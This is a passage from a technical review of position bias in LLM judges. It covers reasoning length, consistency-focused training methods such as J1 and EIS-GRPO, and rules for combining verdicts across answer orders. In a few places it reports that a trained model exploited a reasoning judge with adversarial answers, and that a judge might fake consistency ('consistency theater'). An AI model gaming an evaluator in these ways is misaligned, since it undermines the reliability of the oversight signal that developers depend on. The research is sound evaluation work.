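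Dang and colleagues argue that difficulty does not explain this, even though initial guesses are more often wrong on hard questions. The models needed about the same number of tokens to first reach an answer whether or not it conflicted with the initial guess. The extra length came afterward, when the models went back over that answer.

In one of the three models, they also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer. This shortened the reasoning that followed by between 31% and 53%, with little loss of accuracy and sometimes a gain. In a separate experiment, they trained the model to make particular initial guesses and found that wrong guesses lengthened its reasoning, while right ones shortened it.

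Something similar could happen in a pairwise judge whose first impression favors whichever answer comes first. If the better answer is first, the impression agrees with the content and the trace is short. After a swap, the two conflict and the trace is longer, although the pair is as difficult as before. The long traces will end in less biased verdicts if reasoning usually overcomes the impression, and in more biased ones if it usually doesn't. In both cases the bias made the trace longer, so a correlation between length and bias would not show what effect length has.

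In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found this problem with a different kind of bias. They asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet. An estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no bet was mentioned. An unbiased model's estimates would therefore fall on the good side about half the time, but most models' estimates fell there more often.

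The researchers sorted each model's traces into five groups by length. Longer traces tended to show less bias in most models, though not in the Qwen models or Gemini 2.5. Betley and colleagues warn against concluding that the extra reasoning helped, because models tended to reason for longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side. With Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, 92% of traces that began on the good side ended there, compared with 48% of those that began on the bad side.

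Those two rates are enough to produce the pattern. If 80% of short traces begin on the good side but only 40% of long ones do, then 83% of short traces and 66% of long ones will end there. The long traces look much less biased, even though length itself has no effect.

In the same data, final answers were more biased than the first estimates in every model. Bias can therefore grow during a trace even though the longest traces are the least biased, so even a clean truncation experiment would not show how verdicts after long traces compare with verdicts after short ones.

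For other biases, longer reasoning traces are associated with worse answers. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that Qwen3 models were more likely to give a biased output after a longer trace, even after accounting for whether the trace showed signs of overthinking. On tests of social bias, *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that reasoning was longer on average before wrong answers, but the correlations between length and correctness were only −0.15 to −0.23, so length accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in correctness.

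### Studies that set the amount of thinking

A researcher who chooses the amount of thinking in advance avoids most of these problems, because the difficulty of a question can't influence that choice. Betley and colleagues found that higher effort settings reduced bias, both in the donation task and in one where models had to choose at random between two leisure activities. This is much better evidence that more thinking helped than comparing short and long traces. But it concerns how a model's values influence its answers, and more thinking may affect bias from answer order differently.

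The test closest to pairwise judging used choices between two options with no correct answer. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave models 18 dilemmas, mostly about the workplace, 40 times each. Each option was labeled A in half of the runs and B in the other half. They called a dilemma "position-locked" if the model's most common choice was the same letter in both arrangements. The table gives the share of locked dilemmas.

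| Model | Subscription or limited-budget client | Direct access, no reasoning | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | Not available | 22% |

For the two Claude models, the first drop came from changing the software used to reach the model, with reasoning off both times, so the downward trend is weaker evidence that reasoning reduces bias than it appears. Enabling reasoning then reduced the number of locked dilemmas from seven to four for Opus and from five to three for Sonnet. A model that picked letters at random would count as locked on about 34% of dilemmas, so there was little bias left for reasoning to remove. In a similar batch with a smaller token limit, Opus 4.8 produced reasoning in only 18% of runs.

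Won and colleagues also ran a newer model, Claude Opus 5, at five effort levels. The share of runs with any reasoning rose from 0% at the two lowest levels to 22% at the highest, while the number of locked dilemmas stayed at zero or one at every level. More effort did not create a position bias here, and there was almost none to remove. The effort setting changed how often the model reasoned, which is different from how long it reasoned once it started.

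*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) varied the reasoning effort of a judge that scores a single text instead of comparing two. The prompt lists what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the judge writes feedback before choosing a score. Position bias here means favoring a score because of its place in that list. The judge scored every text under ten orderings that put each score in each place equally often, so an unbiased judge would pick each place 20% of the time. On a set of stories, GPT-OSS-20B picked the score listed first 26.4% of the time.

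They then ran this model at low, medium and high reasoning effort and measured how far its choices departed from an even split. The chi-squared statistic, which is larger when the split is more uneven, was 151 at low effort, 43 at medium and 58 at high. On a scale from 0 to 1 that adjusts for the number of judgments, these values are about 0.08, 0.04 and 0.05. Going from low to medium effort roughly halved a small bias, and going from medium to high did not reduce it further.

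Asking for a step-by-step check reduced the spread of the position effects by only 8%, averaged over six judges and two datasets. A prompt that gave the judge worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced it by 34%. The judges were already writing feedback under the standard prompt, so the 8% reduction comes from comparing one kind of rationale with another.

The effect of longer reasoning also varies in other judging tasks. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from about 2,400 tokens to 10,400 left its agreement on which proofs should pass at 84%. Ten of its 200 decisions changed, but the changes canceled out. For GPT-OSS-120B, agreement rose from 72% at the lowest reasoning effort to 84% at the highest. The study graded proofs one at a time, so it did not test position bias.

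### A thinking limit is not a thinking length

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, measured how six biases known from human psychology change with the amount of thinking: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation. The study tested four reasoning models with limits of up to 8,192 thinking tokens and compared them with three models that have no thinking mode. The size of the bias did not reliably fall with more thinking in any of the four reasoning models. The study did not test order effects, so this result bears on position bias only by analogy.

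The study's method offers the more useful lesson for swap tests. Kraishan recorded the average number of thinking tokens the models actually produced under each limit.

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

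GPT-5.1 thought for about the same length under every limit above zero, because the relay service converted token limits into an effort level. R1 and Qwen3 could not run without thinking and often exceeded the 1,024-token limit. Only Haiku's thinking varied much in length, mostly between zero and a few hundred tokens. A plot of bias against the requested limits would have shown a flat line up to 8,192 tokens for models that never came near that length.

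### A test for pairwise judges

To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of difficulty, the same judge would have to compare the same pairs at several reasoning lengths, with repeated runs in both answer orders. Comparing a judge before and after training would not isolate the effect of length, because training can change much else about the judge along with the length of its reasoning.

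With *a* and *b* again standing for how often the judge picks an answer when it comes first and when it comes second, the effect of length on directional bias is the average over all pairs of:

(*a*<sub>long</sub> − *b*<sub>long</sub>) − (*a*<sub>short</sub> − *b*<sub>short</sub>)

Each pair is compared only with itself, so differences in difficulty between pairs don't matter. To catch order effects that cancel out in this average, the researchers should also subtract same-order disagreement from the flip rate at each length. They should report near-tie pairs separately, because thinking might help when one answer is better but hurt when neither is.

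With 300 pairs, two orders, three lengths and ten runs of each combination, the experiment needs 18,000 judgments. That would usually be enough to detect a 5-point change in directional bias on those pairs, even if every verdict were as noisy as a coin toss.

The hard part is controlling the length of the reasoning, because cutting a trace short may force the judge to choose before it has reached a verdict. When Villuri and colleagues forced a choice in that situation, their judges nearly always chose the answer that came first. The interruption would then make short traces look biased.

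*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) lengthens traces by inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model has produced too few thinking tokens. But that word can itself add bias, as it did for the DeepSeek models when it came between two answers, so a neutral phrase would be a useful control. Effort settings interfere least with the reasoning, but they may not change its length, as Kraishan's figures show. An effect that appeared with both effort settings and forced lengths would be much more convincing than an effect with either alone.

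Researchers should also keep every run in its assigned group, even if its trace came out too long or too short. Discarding those runs would make the groups differ in difficulty again, because hard pairs are the most likely to overrun a limit.

A further set of runs with no control over length would show whether the judge's longer traces naturally go with more flips. If they do, the controlled runs can help explain why:

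| Order effect when the same pairs get more thinking | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Grows | Extra thinking adds position bias |
| Stays the same | Difficult pairs produce both long traces and flips |
| Shrinks | Thinking reduces the bias, but difficult pairs still flip more |

The uncontrolled runs would also show whether a first impression affects the judge's reasoning. If a judge initially favors the first slot, its traces should be longer when the better answer comes second than when it comes first. Differences in difficulty between pairs could not explain this gap, because the comparison is between two orders of the same pair.

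## Judges trained to give the same verdict in both orders

Some developers have trained several copies of one judge on the same pairs, using a different reward for each. Comparing the copies can show which rewards make the rationale and the verdict depend less on answer order.

Most of these judges learn through group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The judge writes several rationales and verdicts for the same prompt, each of which earns a reward, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

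advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), judges usually receive a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and every token in the output gets the same credit.

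This reward does little to discourage position bias on pairs the judge can't tell apart. Always picking the first slot earns an average of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Training may have no effect on this habit, because the outputs are all right in one order and all wrong in the other, so each output's reward equals its group's average and all the advantages are zero.

### J1's reward for being right twice

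In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on both orders of each pair of answers together. They first built 22,000 synthetic pairs in which they knew the better answer. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot users, a language model produced the worse answer by altering the instruction and answering the altered version, so the answer was plausible but didn't fit the original request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer reached a wrong result.

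They then put both orders of each pair in the same training batch, and the judge wrote five rationales and verdicts for each order. In the version with a consistency reward, the judge received a reward of 1 only if it picked the better answer in both orders and nothing if it was right in just one, so always picking the first answer no longer earned a reward.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs drawn from tests with checkable answers.

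| Version | Accuracy in each order | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% / 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| J1, one order of each pair | 58.3% / 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| J1, both orders | 59.2% / 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| J1, both orders and consistency reward | 58.4% / 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Training on a single order of each pair lowered the flip rate by 7.4 points. Adding the other order did not lower it further, probably because the judge still earned its reward for each verdict separately. The order in single-order training was also random, so favoring one slot had never earned more reward than guessing. The consistency reward lowered the flip rate by another 8.1 points, while accuracy in a single order hardly changed.

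JudgeBench gives a different picture.

| Version | Accuracy in each order | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% / 42.3% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| J1, one order of each pair | 48.3% / 59.4% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| J1, both orders | 63.1% / 51.4% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| J1, both orders and consistency reward | 52.3% / 64.6% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

On JudgeBench, adding the second order lowered the flip rate by 5.2 points, and adding the consistency reward lowered it by only 1.7. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so these changes amount to about 18 and 6 pairs. PPE Correctness is 36 times as large, so it is the better guide to what each change contributed.

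The judge shows a bias toward one slot on JudgeBench, because its accuracy depends on the order of the answers. The untrained model was 25 points more accurate in the first order, while the version trained with the consistency reward was 12 points more accurate in the second. Training therefore weakened the bias and reversed its direction.

The larger J1 judge, with 70 billion parameters, flipped its verdict on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs and 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs after training on both orders without the consistency reward. Both rates are lower than the small judge's rates with that reward.

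### Long reasoning was not enough

J1 improved without very long rationales, which settled at about 500 tokens for most of the pairwise versions. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from R1. This training taught the models to write long traces but not specifically to judge. The last two columns show position-consistent accuracy.

| Judge | RewardBench accuracy | JudgeBench, both orders | FollowBenchEval, both orders |
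|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| R1-distilled 8B | 73.7% | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| J1 8B, no consistency reward | 85.7% | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.4% | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| R1-distilled 70B | 86.9% | 46.0% | 54.6% |
| J1 70B, no consistency reward | 93.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |

The distilled models were more accurate than their base models on RewardBench but slightly less accurate on JudgeBench, where the drops of six and nine pairs are too small to show clear harm. On FollowBenchEval, which tests whether answers satisfy several constraints at once, the distilled models did better, especially the smaller one.

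*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports both consistency and position-consistent accuracy, so readers can separate verdicts that change when the answers are swapped from mistakes made in both orders. Its benchmark, ReasoningJudgeBench, has 1,483 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, and the prompt did not allow ties.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Flipped |
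|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.3% | 25.2% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 58.5% | 14.4% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 22.1% | 18.3% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 73.1% | 14.4% | 12.5% |

R1 made far fewer stable mistakes than V3 but flipped about as often, much as in the earlier comparison on preference data. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 flipped least often, so a judge can reason at length and still be highly consistent. But GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, flipped less often than R1.

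RM-R1-32B, a judge trained on long reasoning traces and then with GRPO, wrote about 1,800 tokens per judgment on JudgeBench. J4R, a 7-billion-parameter judge, wrote about 270. On ReasoningJudgeBench, RM-R1 gave the same verdict in both orders on 66% of pairs, and J4R did so on 81%. The two judges started from different models, but the result suggests that longer reasoning is not the main source of consistency.

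### J4R's shared comparison group

J4R changes how GRPO calculates the advantage and leaves the reward for each verdict alone. Its method, equivalent initial state GRPO (EIS-GRPO), treats the two orders as versions of the same problem. The judge writes 16 rationales and verdicts for each order, and every output is then compared both with all 32 and with the 16 from its own order:

advantage = (*R* − *m*<sub>all</sub>) / *s*<sub>all</sub> + (*R* − *m*<sub>own</sub>) / *s*<sub>own</sub>

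Here *R* is the output's reward, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose a judge that favors the first slot is right in 12 of 16 outputs when the better answer comes first, but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second. With a reward of 1 or 0, the advantages are:

| Verdict | Compared with all 32 | Compared with own order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
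| Right, better answer first | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Wrong, better answer first | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Right, better answer second | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Wrong, better answer second | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

Ordinary GRPO uses only the own-order column. The shared column matters most when the judge picks the first slot in all 32 outputs. The own-order comparison then gives no signal, and neither would J1's consistency reward, because every output would earn zero. The shared comparison still gives −1 to each of the 16 wrong verdicts, which discourages picking the first slot when the better answer is in the second. But a right verdict earns the same reward whether or not the judge is also right in the other order, so EIS-GRPO, unlike J1, doesn't reward agreement between the two orders.

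Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to mathematics and reading problems, and compared several training methods.

| Training | JudgeBench, right in both | JudgeBench, consistent | ReasoningJudgeBench, right in both | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| Imitating a larger model's rationales | 42.9% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 57.1% |
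| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| GRPO, both orders separately | 51.1% | 76.0% | 38.8% | 71.6% |
| Shared comparison only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

The fairest comparison for EIS-GRPO is with GRPO on both orders separately, which used the same number of outputs per order and the same number of updates. EIS-GRPO was 5 points more consistent on JudgeBench and 9 points more consistent on ReasoningJudgeBench. Doubling the outputs in the separate version took twice the training time and narrowed both gaps to about 3 points.

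Some of the remaining difference may be due to chance. When Xu and colleagues varied the total number of outputs in EIS-GRPO, consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench was 74.9% with 16 outputs, 72.5% with 24, 80.5% with 32 and 80.0% with 64. The dip at 24 suggests that results can vary by a few points between training runs.

It is also unclear why the shared comparison had almost no effect by itself. Xu and colleagues argue that it gives too little encouragement to good outputs in the order where the judge performs badly. Their worked example uses rewards of 1.0 and 0.0 alongside 1.5, but J4R's reward, which adds or subtracts half a point for formatting, can only be 1.5, 0.5 or −0.5. Among correctly formatted outputs, a correct verdict always scores above the shared average if any output is wrong.

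Training the judge to imitate rationales that had led to correct verdicts made it less consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. This shows that a judge can learn to write like a better judge and still be influenced by the order of the answers.

### Can a judge learn to be consistently wrong?

Rewarding consistency might teach a judge to repeat its mistakes. J1 gives no reward for a pair of wrong verdicts, but its consistency reward still favors any rule that ignores order, even one that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose a judge can't tell which of two answers is better and picks the longer one, which is the better answer half the time. Its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for tossing a coin separately in each order and 0 for always picking the answer shown first.

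The accuracy columns show how often this may have happened. The share of pairs judged right in neither order is 100% minus the two single-order accuracies, plus the share judged right in both. On PPE Correctness, this gives:

| 8B judge | Right in both orders | Right in one | Right in neither | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% | 54.4% |
| J1, both orders | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% | 58.8% |
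| J1, with consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| EvalPlanner | 37.3% | 30.8% | 31.9% | 52.7% |

The share right in one order is sometimes a little higher than the reported flip rate, probably because some outputs contained no usable verdict.

The consistency reward reduced the share of pairs judged correctly in only one order by 10.6 points. The share judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share judged correctly in neither rose by 5.8. A judge that decided those pairs by a single coin toss and kept the result after the swap would produce roughly the same split. The objection is therefore partly correct. The reward did not make the judge less accurate overall, but on this benchmark it added about as many consistent mistakes as consistent correct verdicts.

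The results look better on JudgeBench, where the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 3.4 points and the share judged correctly in neither rose by 1.0. Together, though, these changes amount to only about 15 pairs.

J4R's gains also come mostly from fewer flips. Its position-consistent accuracy rose by more than 7 points on both JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench. But its average accuracy, which is position-consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate, rose only from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench, so someone who runs the judge once per pair would see little improvement.

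EvalPlanner shows more clearly the risk of relying on the flip rate. This judge writes an evaluation plan and then carries it out. It learned from the same synthetic pairs as J1, but through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer good outputs over bad ones. On PPE Correctness, it flipped on only 25.7% of pairs, fewer than J1 did with its consistency reward, but its average accuracy was lower than the untrained model's.

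Stable mistakes could matter more when the judge is used to train another model. If the judge has replaced its preference for the first slot with one for long answers, the model could exploit the new preference but not the old one. J1's experiments don't show which rules the judge used on the pairs where swapping the answers stopped changing its verdict. But models can learn to exploit a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored highly on a benchmark by learning to write adversarial answers.

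### Rewards for agreement itself

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, combine a shared comparison group with a direct reward for agreement between orders. Apart from small adjustments for length and format, the reward for a verdict is 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus λ if it matches the verdict from the other order or minus λ if it doesn't. A judge that is wrong in both orders therefore gets an average of −1 + λ per verdict, while one that is right in only one order gets −λ. If λ is greater than one half, the judge gets a higher reward for being wrong in both orders than for being right in one.

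The agreement reward in *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) tests a narrower kind of consistency. MJ1 judges answers that contain images. It first writes notes that describe the images and check each answer's claims against them, then evaluates and scores the answers. The researchers swap the answers and every reference to them in the notes, and the judge rewrites only the evaluation and scores. This tests whether the final steps depend on the answers' order when the notes are equivalent. It can't detect whether the judge would have written different notes had it seen the answers in the other order. J1 tests this by having the judge write a new rationale for each order.

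Before Kumar and colleagues added this reward, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the two positions held the better answer equally often. Afterward, its choices were close to even. The overall preference for the first answer had largely disappeared, but the judge could still be changing its verdict when the answers were swapped, with flips in opposite directions canceling out. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might learn "consistency theater", in which it writes coherent notes that stay consistent when the answers are swapped but have little to do with the images.

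### New answers and near-ties

Consistency learned on one set of answers may not carry over to another. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. After training with imitation and DPO, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge had a position-consistent accuracy of 71.4% on the older models' answers and 65.2% on the newer models' answers. The untrained model's accuracy fell by less, from 40.8% to 38.0%, so harder answers don't explain the whole drop. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was about 3 points with or without training. These figures don't distinguish verdicts that changed with the order from verdicts that were wrong in both orders.

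The flip rates for J1 and J4R come from pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, so they also don't measure how the trained judges handle near-ties. J1's consistency reward requires a label for the better answer. A reward for agreement alone wouldn't need a label, but it would reward even an arbitrary choice if the judge picked the same answer in both orders. Declaring a tie would often be more sensible than choosing arbitrarily, but neither judge has that option.

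Neither study used the same rewards to train a judge that gives only a verdict. The improvements therefore show that rewards can make a reasoning judge more consistent, but not whether the rationale was necessary for that gain.

### Scoring each answer alone

Another approach is to train the judge to score one answer at a time. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) reward a judge when these separate scores agree with its pairwise verdict. They report how much each training stage adds to agreement with the labels, but not how much it adds to consistency when the answers are swapped.

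Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version of J1, which writes a rationale about a single answer and gives that answer a score from 0 to 10, with one decimal place allowed. They trained it on the same pairs as the pairwise judge and rewarded it for giving the better answer the higher score. Because it scores each answer separately, swapping the answers cannot change its verdict, but it can give both the same score.

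| Judge | PPE Correctness, right in both orders | PPE Correctness, flips or ties | JudgeBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise 8B, with consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| Pointwise 8B | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |
| Pairwise 70B, no consistency reward | 61.2% | 21.9% | 60.0% | 20.6% |
| Pointwise 70B | 65.0% | 13.7% | 60.0% | 16.6% |

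The pointwise judges do much better by this measure, especially at the smaller size. Scoring the answers separately removes the flips, but many of them become mistakes in both orders. If a tie counts as half right, the 8B pointwise judge's accuracy on PPE Correctness is 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average of 58.3%, though it is still 3 points ahead on JudgeBench. The 70B pointwise judge is slightly behind on both benchmarks.

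Ties result partly from using a single score. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the 70B pointwise judge's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.0% to 74.8%, slightly above the 73.7% that the pairwise judge reached with a majority vote over 32 verdicts in one order. On the part of PPE based on human preferences, the pairwise judge was still more accurate, at 67.0% to 65.1%. Seeing both answers may help more when the choice is a matter of preference. Whitehouse and colleagues also found that the pairwise judge, when asked for scores, left a wider gap between the better answer's score and the worse one's.

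When a judge is used to train another model, pointwise judging takes less compute because it needs only one judgment per answer. If a pairwise judge compares every answer with every other, the number of judgments grows with the square of the number of answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long.

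J1's pointwise judge is also less exposed to the bias that Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found among listed scores, because its prompt gives a range instead of a list.

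## Combining the verdicts from both orders

Even after training for consistency, J4R changed its verdict on about a fifth of pairs. Anyone who runs a judge in both orders needs a rule for such pairs. Suppose a judge compares the two basil answers again, this time giving each a score out of 10 and a probability of being the better one.

| Order | Paper towel's score | Glass of water's score | Probability that paper towel is better |
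|---|---|---|---|
| Paper towel first | 9 | 6 | 90% |
| Glass of water first | 6 | 7 | 30% |

The judge prefers whichever answer comes first. Five common rules turn these numbers into four different results.

| Rule | What happens to this pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | The judge runs once, in an order chosen by coin toss | Each answer wins half the time |
| Agreement or else a tie | The two winners differ | Tie |
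| Dropping inconsistent pairs | The two winners differ | No result |
| Averaging scores | 7.5 for paper towel, 6.5 for glass of water | Paper towel wins |
| Pooling probabilities | (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60% | Paper towel wins |

### Random order, ties and dropped pairs

Randomizing the order takes the least compute because it needs only one run per pair. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) and most other studies of order effects run both orders, but *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives sample code for the single-run method. The code picks the order at random, prompts the judge for a brief justification and a verdict, then maps the verdict back to the original labels. Over a whole benchmark, neither model gains from its position. Each individual verdict is still as biased as before, so the rule suits win rates better than preference labels.

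Under the second rule, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and otherwise the pair is a tie. The rule's effect on accuracy depends on whether a tie can be correct. If every pair has a better answer and a tie counts as wrong, the rule's accuracy equals the position-consistent accuracy, which is lower than the average accuracy over the two orders whenever the judge flips on any pair.

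Soumik (2026), another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested this rule on 400 MT-bench comparisons, where the human labels include ties. The rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the labels by 4.7 points, but the gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 7.3 points from a single run with step-by-step analysis, and 11.5 points when the prompt also included a scoring rubric and the judge saw both orders. The swap's share of the 11.5-point gain is unknown because the rubric was added at the same time.

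Dropping inconsistent pairs limits the result to pairs on which the judge picked the same winner in both orders. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, 62 kept the same winner and 38 flipped. Suppose model X won 42 of the stable pairs and model Y won 20. Counting each flipped pair as half a win gives X a win rate of 61%, which is also what X would average if each pair were judged once in random order. Dropping the flipped pairs gives X 42 wins out of 62, or 68%. Another judge would drop different pairs, so its win rate would describe a different set.

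The dropped pairs are also harder for the judge. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small judges on JudgeBench. In the original order, the judges picked the right answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the answers did not flip the verdict, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did. Measuring accuracy only on the remaining pairs would therefore make a judge look better than it is. If developers drop such pairs from training data, the model also trains on fewer close comparisons.

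### What averaging cancels

Averaging scores cancels a slot preference for the same reason that *BayesJudge* could separate quality from position: a swap reverses only one of them. *The Format is the Filter* expresses this with two equations. Let *q* be the judge's preference for one answer over the other, and *b* the advantage of the first slot. The first slot's lead is then:

answer in the first slot: *v*<sub>1</sub> = *q* + *b*

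answer in the second slot: *v*<sub>2</sub> = −*q* + *b*

The judge's preference, *q*, is half the difference between the two leads, and the effect of being first, *b*, is half their sum. For the basil pair, the first answer leads by 3 points when it is the paper towel answer and by 1 point when it is the other. The judge therefore prefers the paper towel answer by 1 point and adds 2 points for being first. Averaging each answer's scores across the two orders leaves only the 1-point preference.

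The paper applied this to judges' comparisons of each candidate answer with a fixed reference answer, scored on a five-step scale from −2 to +2. For its DeepSeek judge, *q* was −0.52 and *b* was −0.33, so a candidate scored an average of 0.85 points below the reference when it came first and 0.19 below when it came second. The same judge declared a tie 95.8% of the time when it compared the reference answer with itself, so a test with identical answers would have missed most of this bias. Soumik's finding that position bias is now negligible is based on such a test.

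The cancellation is exact only if the slot has the same effect in both orders. A judge that already gives an answer +2 cannot rate it higher when it moves to the favored slot, so the paper warns of distortion near the ends of the scale. Any two leads can be solved for *q* and *b*, so a single swap cannot show whether the equations hold for that pair.

Run-to-run noise does not cancel, because it differs between the two runs. Suppose the first slot's lead has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs. Averaging one run from each order reduces this to 1.4 points, and the paper towel answer, which is really better by 1 point, would still lose about 24% of the time. With five runs in each order, it would lose about 6% of the time.

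### Deciding before or after pooling

The fifth rule averages the judge's probabilities from the two orders, then picks a winner. In their 2025 study of the judgment distribution, Wang and colleagues compared this with reaching a verdict in each order and combining the two. When they combined verdicts, a win for an answer in one order and a tie in the other counted as a win for that answer. Soumik's version of the rule for combining verdicts would have counted it as a tie.

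The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, counting a tie as half right. The tie shares come from the relationship between accuracy and mean squared error used earlier. The last column estimates how often pooling was right on the tied pairs, assuming pooling did not change the results on other pairs.

| Judge | Deciding first | Pooling first | Ties when deciding first | Pooled accuracy on those ties |
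|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with rationale | 56.7% | 73.1% | 77% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 52.4% | 66.1% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, with rationale | 88.1% | 88.4% | 8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, without | 89.3% | 90.3% | 7% | 65% |

When Llama wrote a rationale, pooling its probabilities from both orders gained 16.4 points over combining its verdicts, because conflicting verdicts had turned more than three-quarters of its pairs into ties. The probabilities still contained information about which answer it favored. For example, a judge that gives answer A a 90% probability in one order and answer B 70% in the other favors A on average, but combining only the verdicts produces a tie. GPT-4o had few ties, so the choice of rule made little difference.

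Pooling before deciding is one way to keep this information. Another is to calculate the strength of the judge's preference in each order and average the two numbers. Wang and colleagues also tried this with Llama and got 73.2%.

Allowing ties made deciding first much worse. When Llama had to pick a winner in each order, its accuracy with a rationale was 68.9% if it decided first and 74.2% if it pooled. Pooling's advantage was 5.3 points, down from 16.4 when ties were allowed. Of the two-, three- and five-option scales the researchers tried, the two-option scale worked best overall.

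Pooling can also turn ties into wrong winners. In mean squared error, a tie counts a quarter as much as a wrong winner, so replacing ties with winners reduces the error only if more than 75% of those winners are right. For Llama, 71% were right, which improved accuracy but raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the pooled preference as a number instead of turning it into a winner gave an error of 0.222, so anyone using the result to train another model may prefer the number.

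### When one rationale leaves little to pool

GPT-4o's pooled probabilities were much less useful when it wrote a rationale before choosing. On the tied pairs, the answer with the higher pooled probability was the right one about 54% of the time with a rationale and 65% without one. Each figure comes from only about 200 pairs, so the difference is only suggestive.

Pooling the probabilities from both orders may help less when the judge writes a rationale first, because the rationale can sharpen its judgment distribution. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution was 0.065 without a rationale and 0.002 with one. If a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.999 in one order and 0.002 in the other, the average is 0.5005. The winner then depends on differences of a few thousandths, which may reflect the wording of the two rationales more than the quality of the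 answers. Llama's distribution stayed much wider, at 0.215 with a rationale, so pooling had more information to combine.

Sampling several rationales in each order could recover the lost information. Suppose every rationale ends in a definite verdict, and over many rationales the judge would favor the paper towel answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The pooled preference is 60%, the average of the two rates, but a small sample often gives a different figure.

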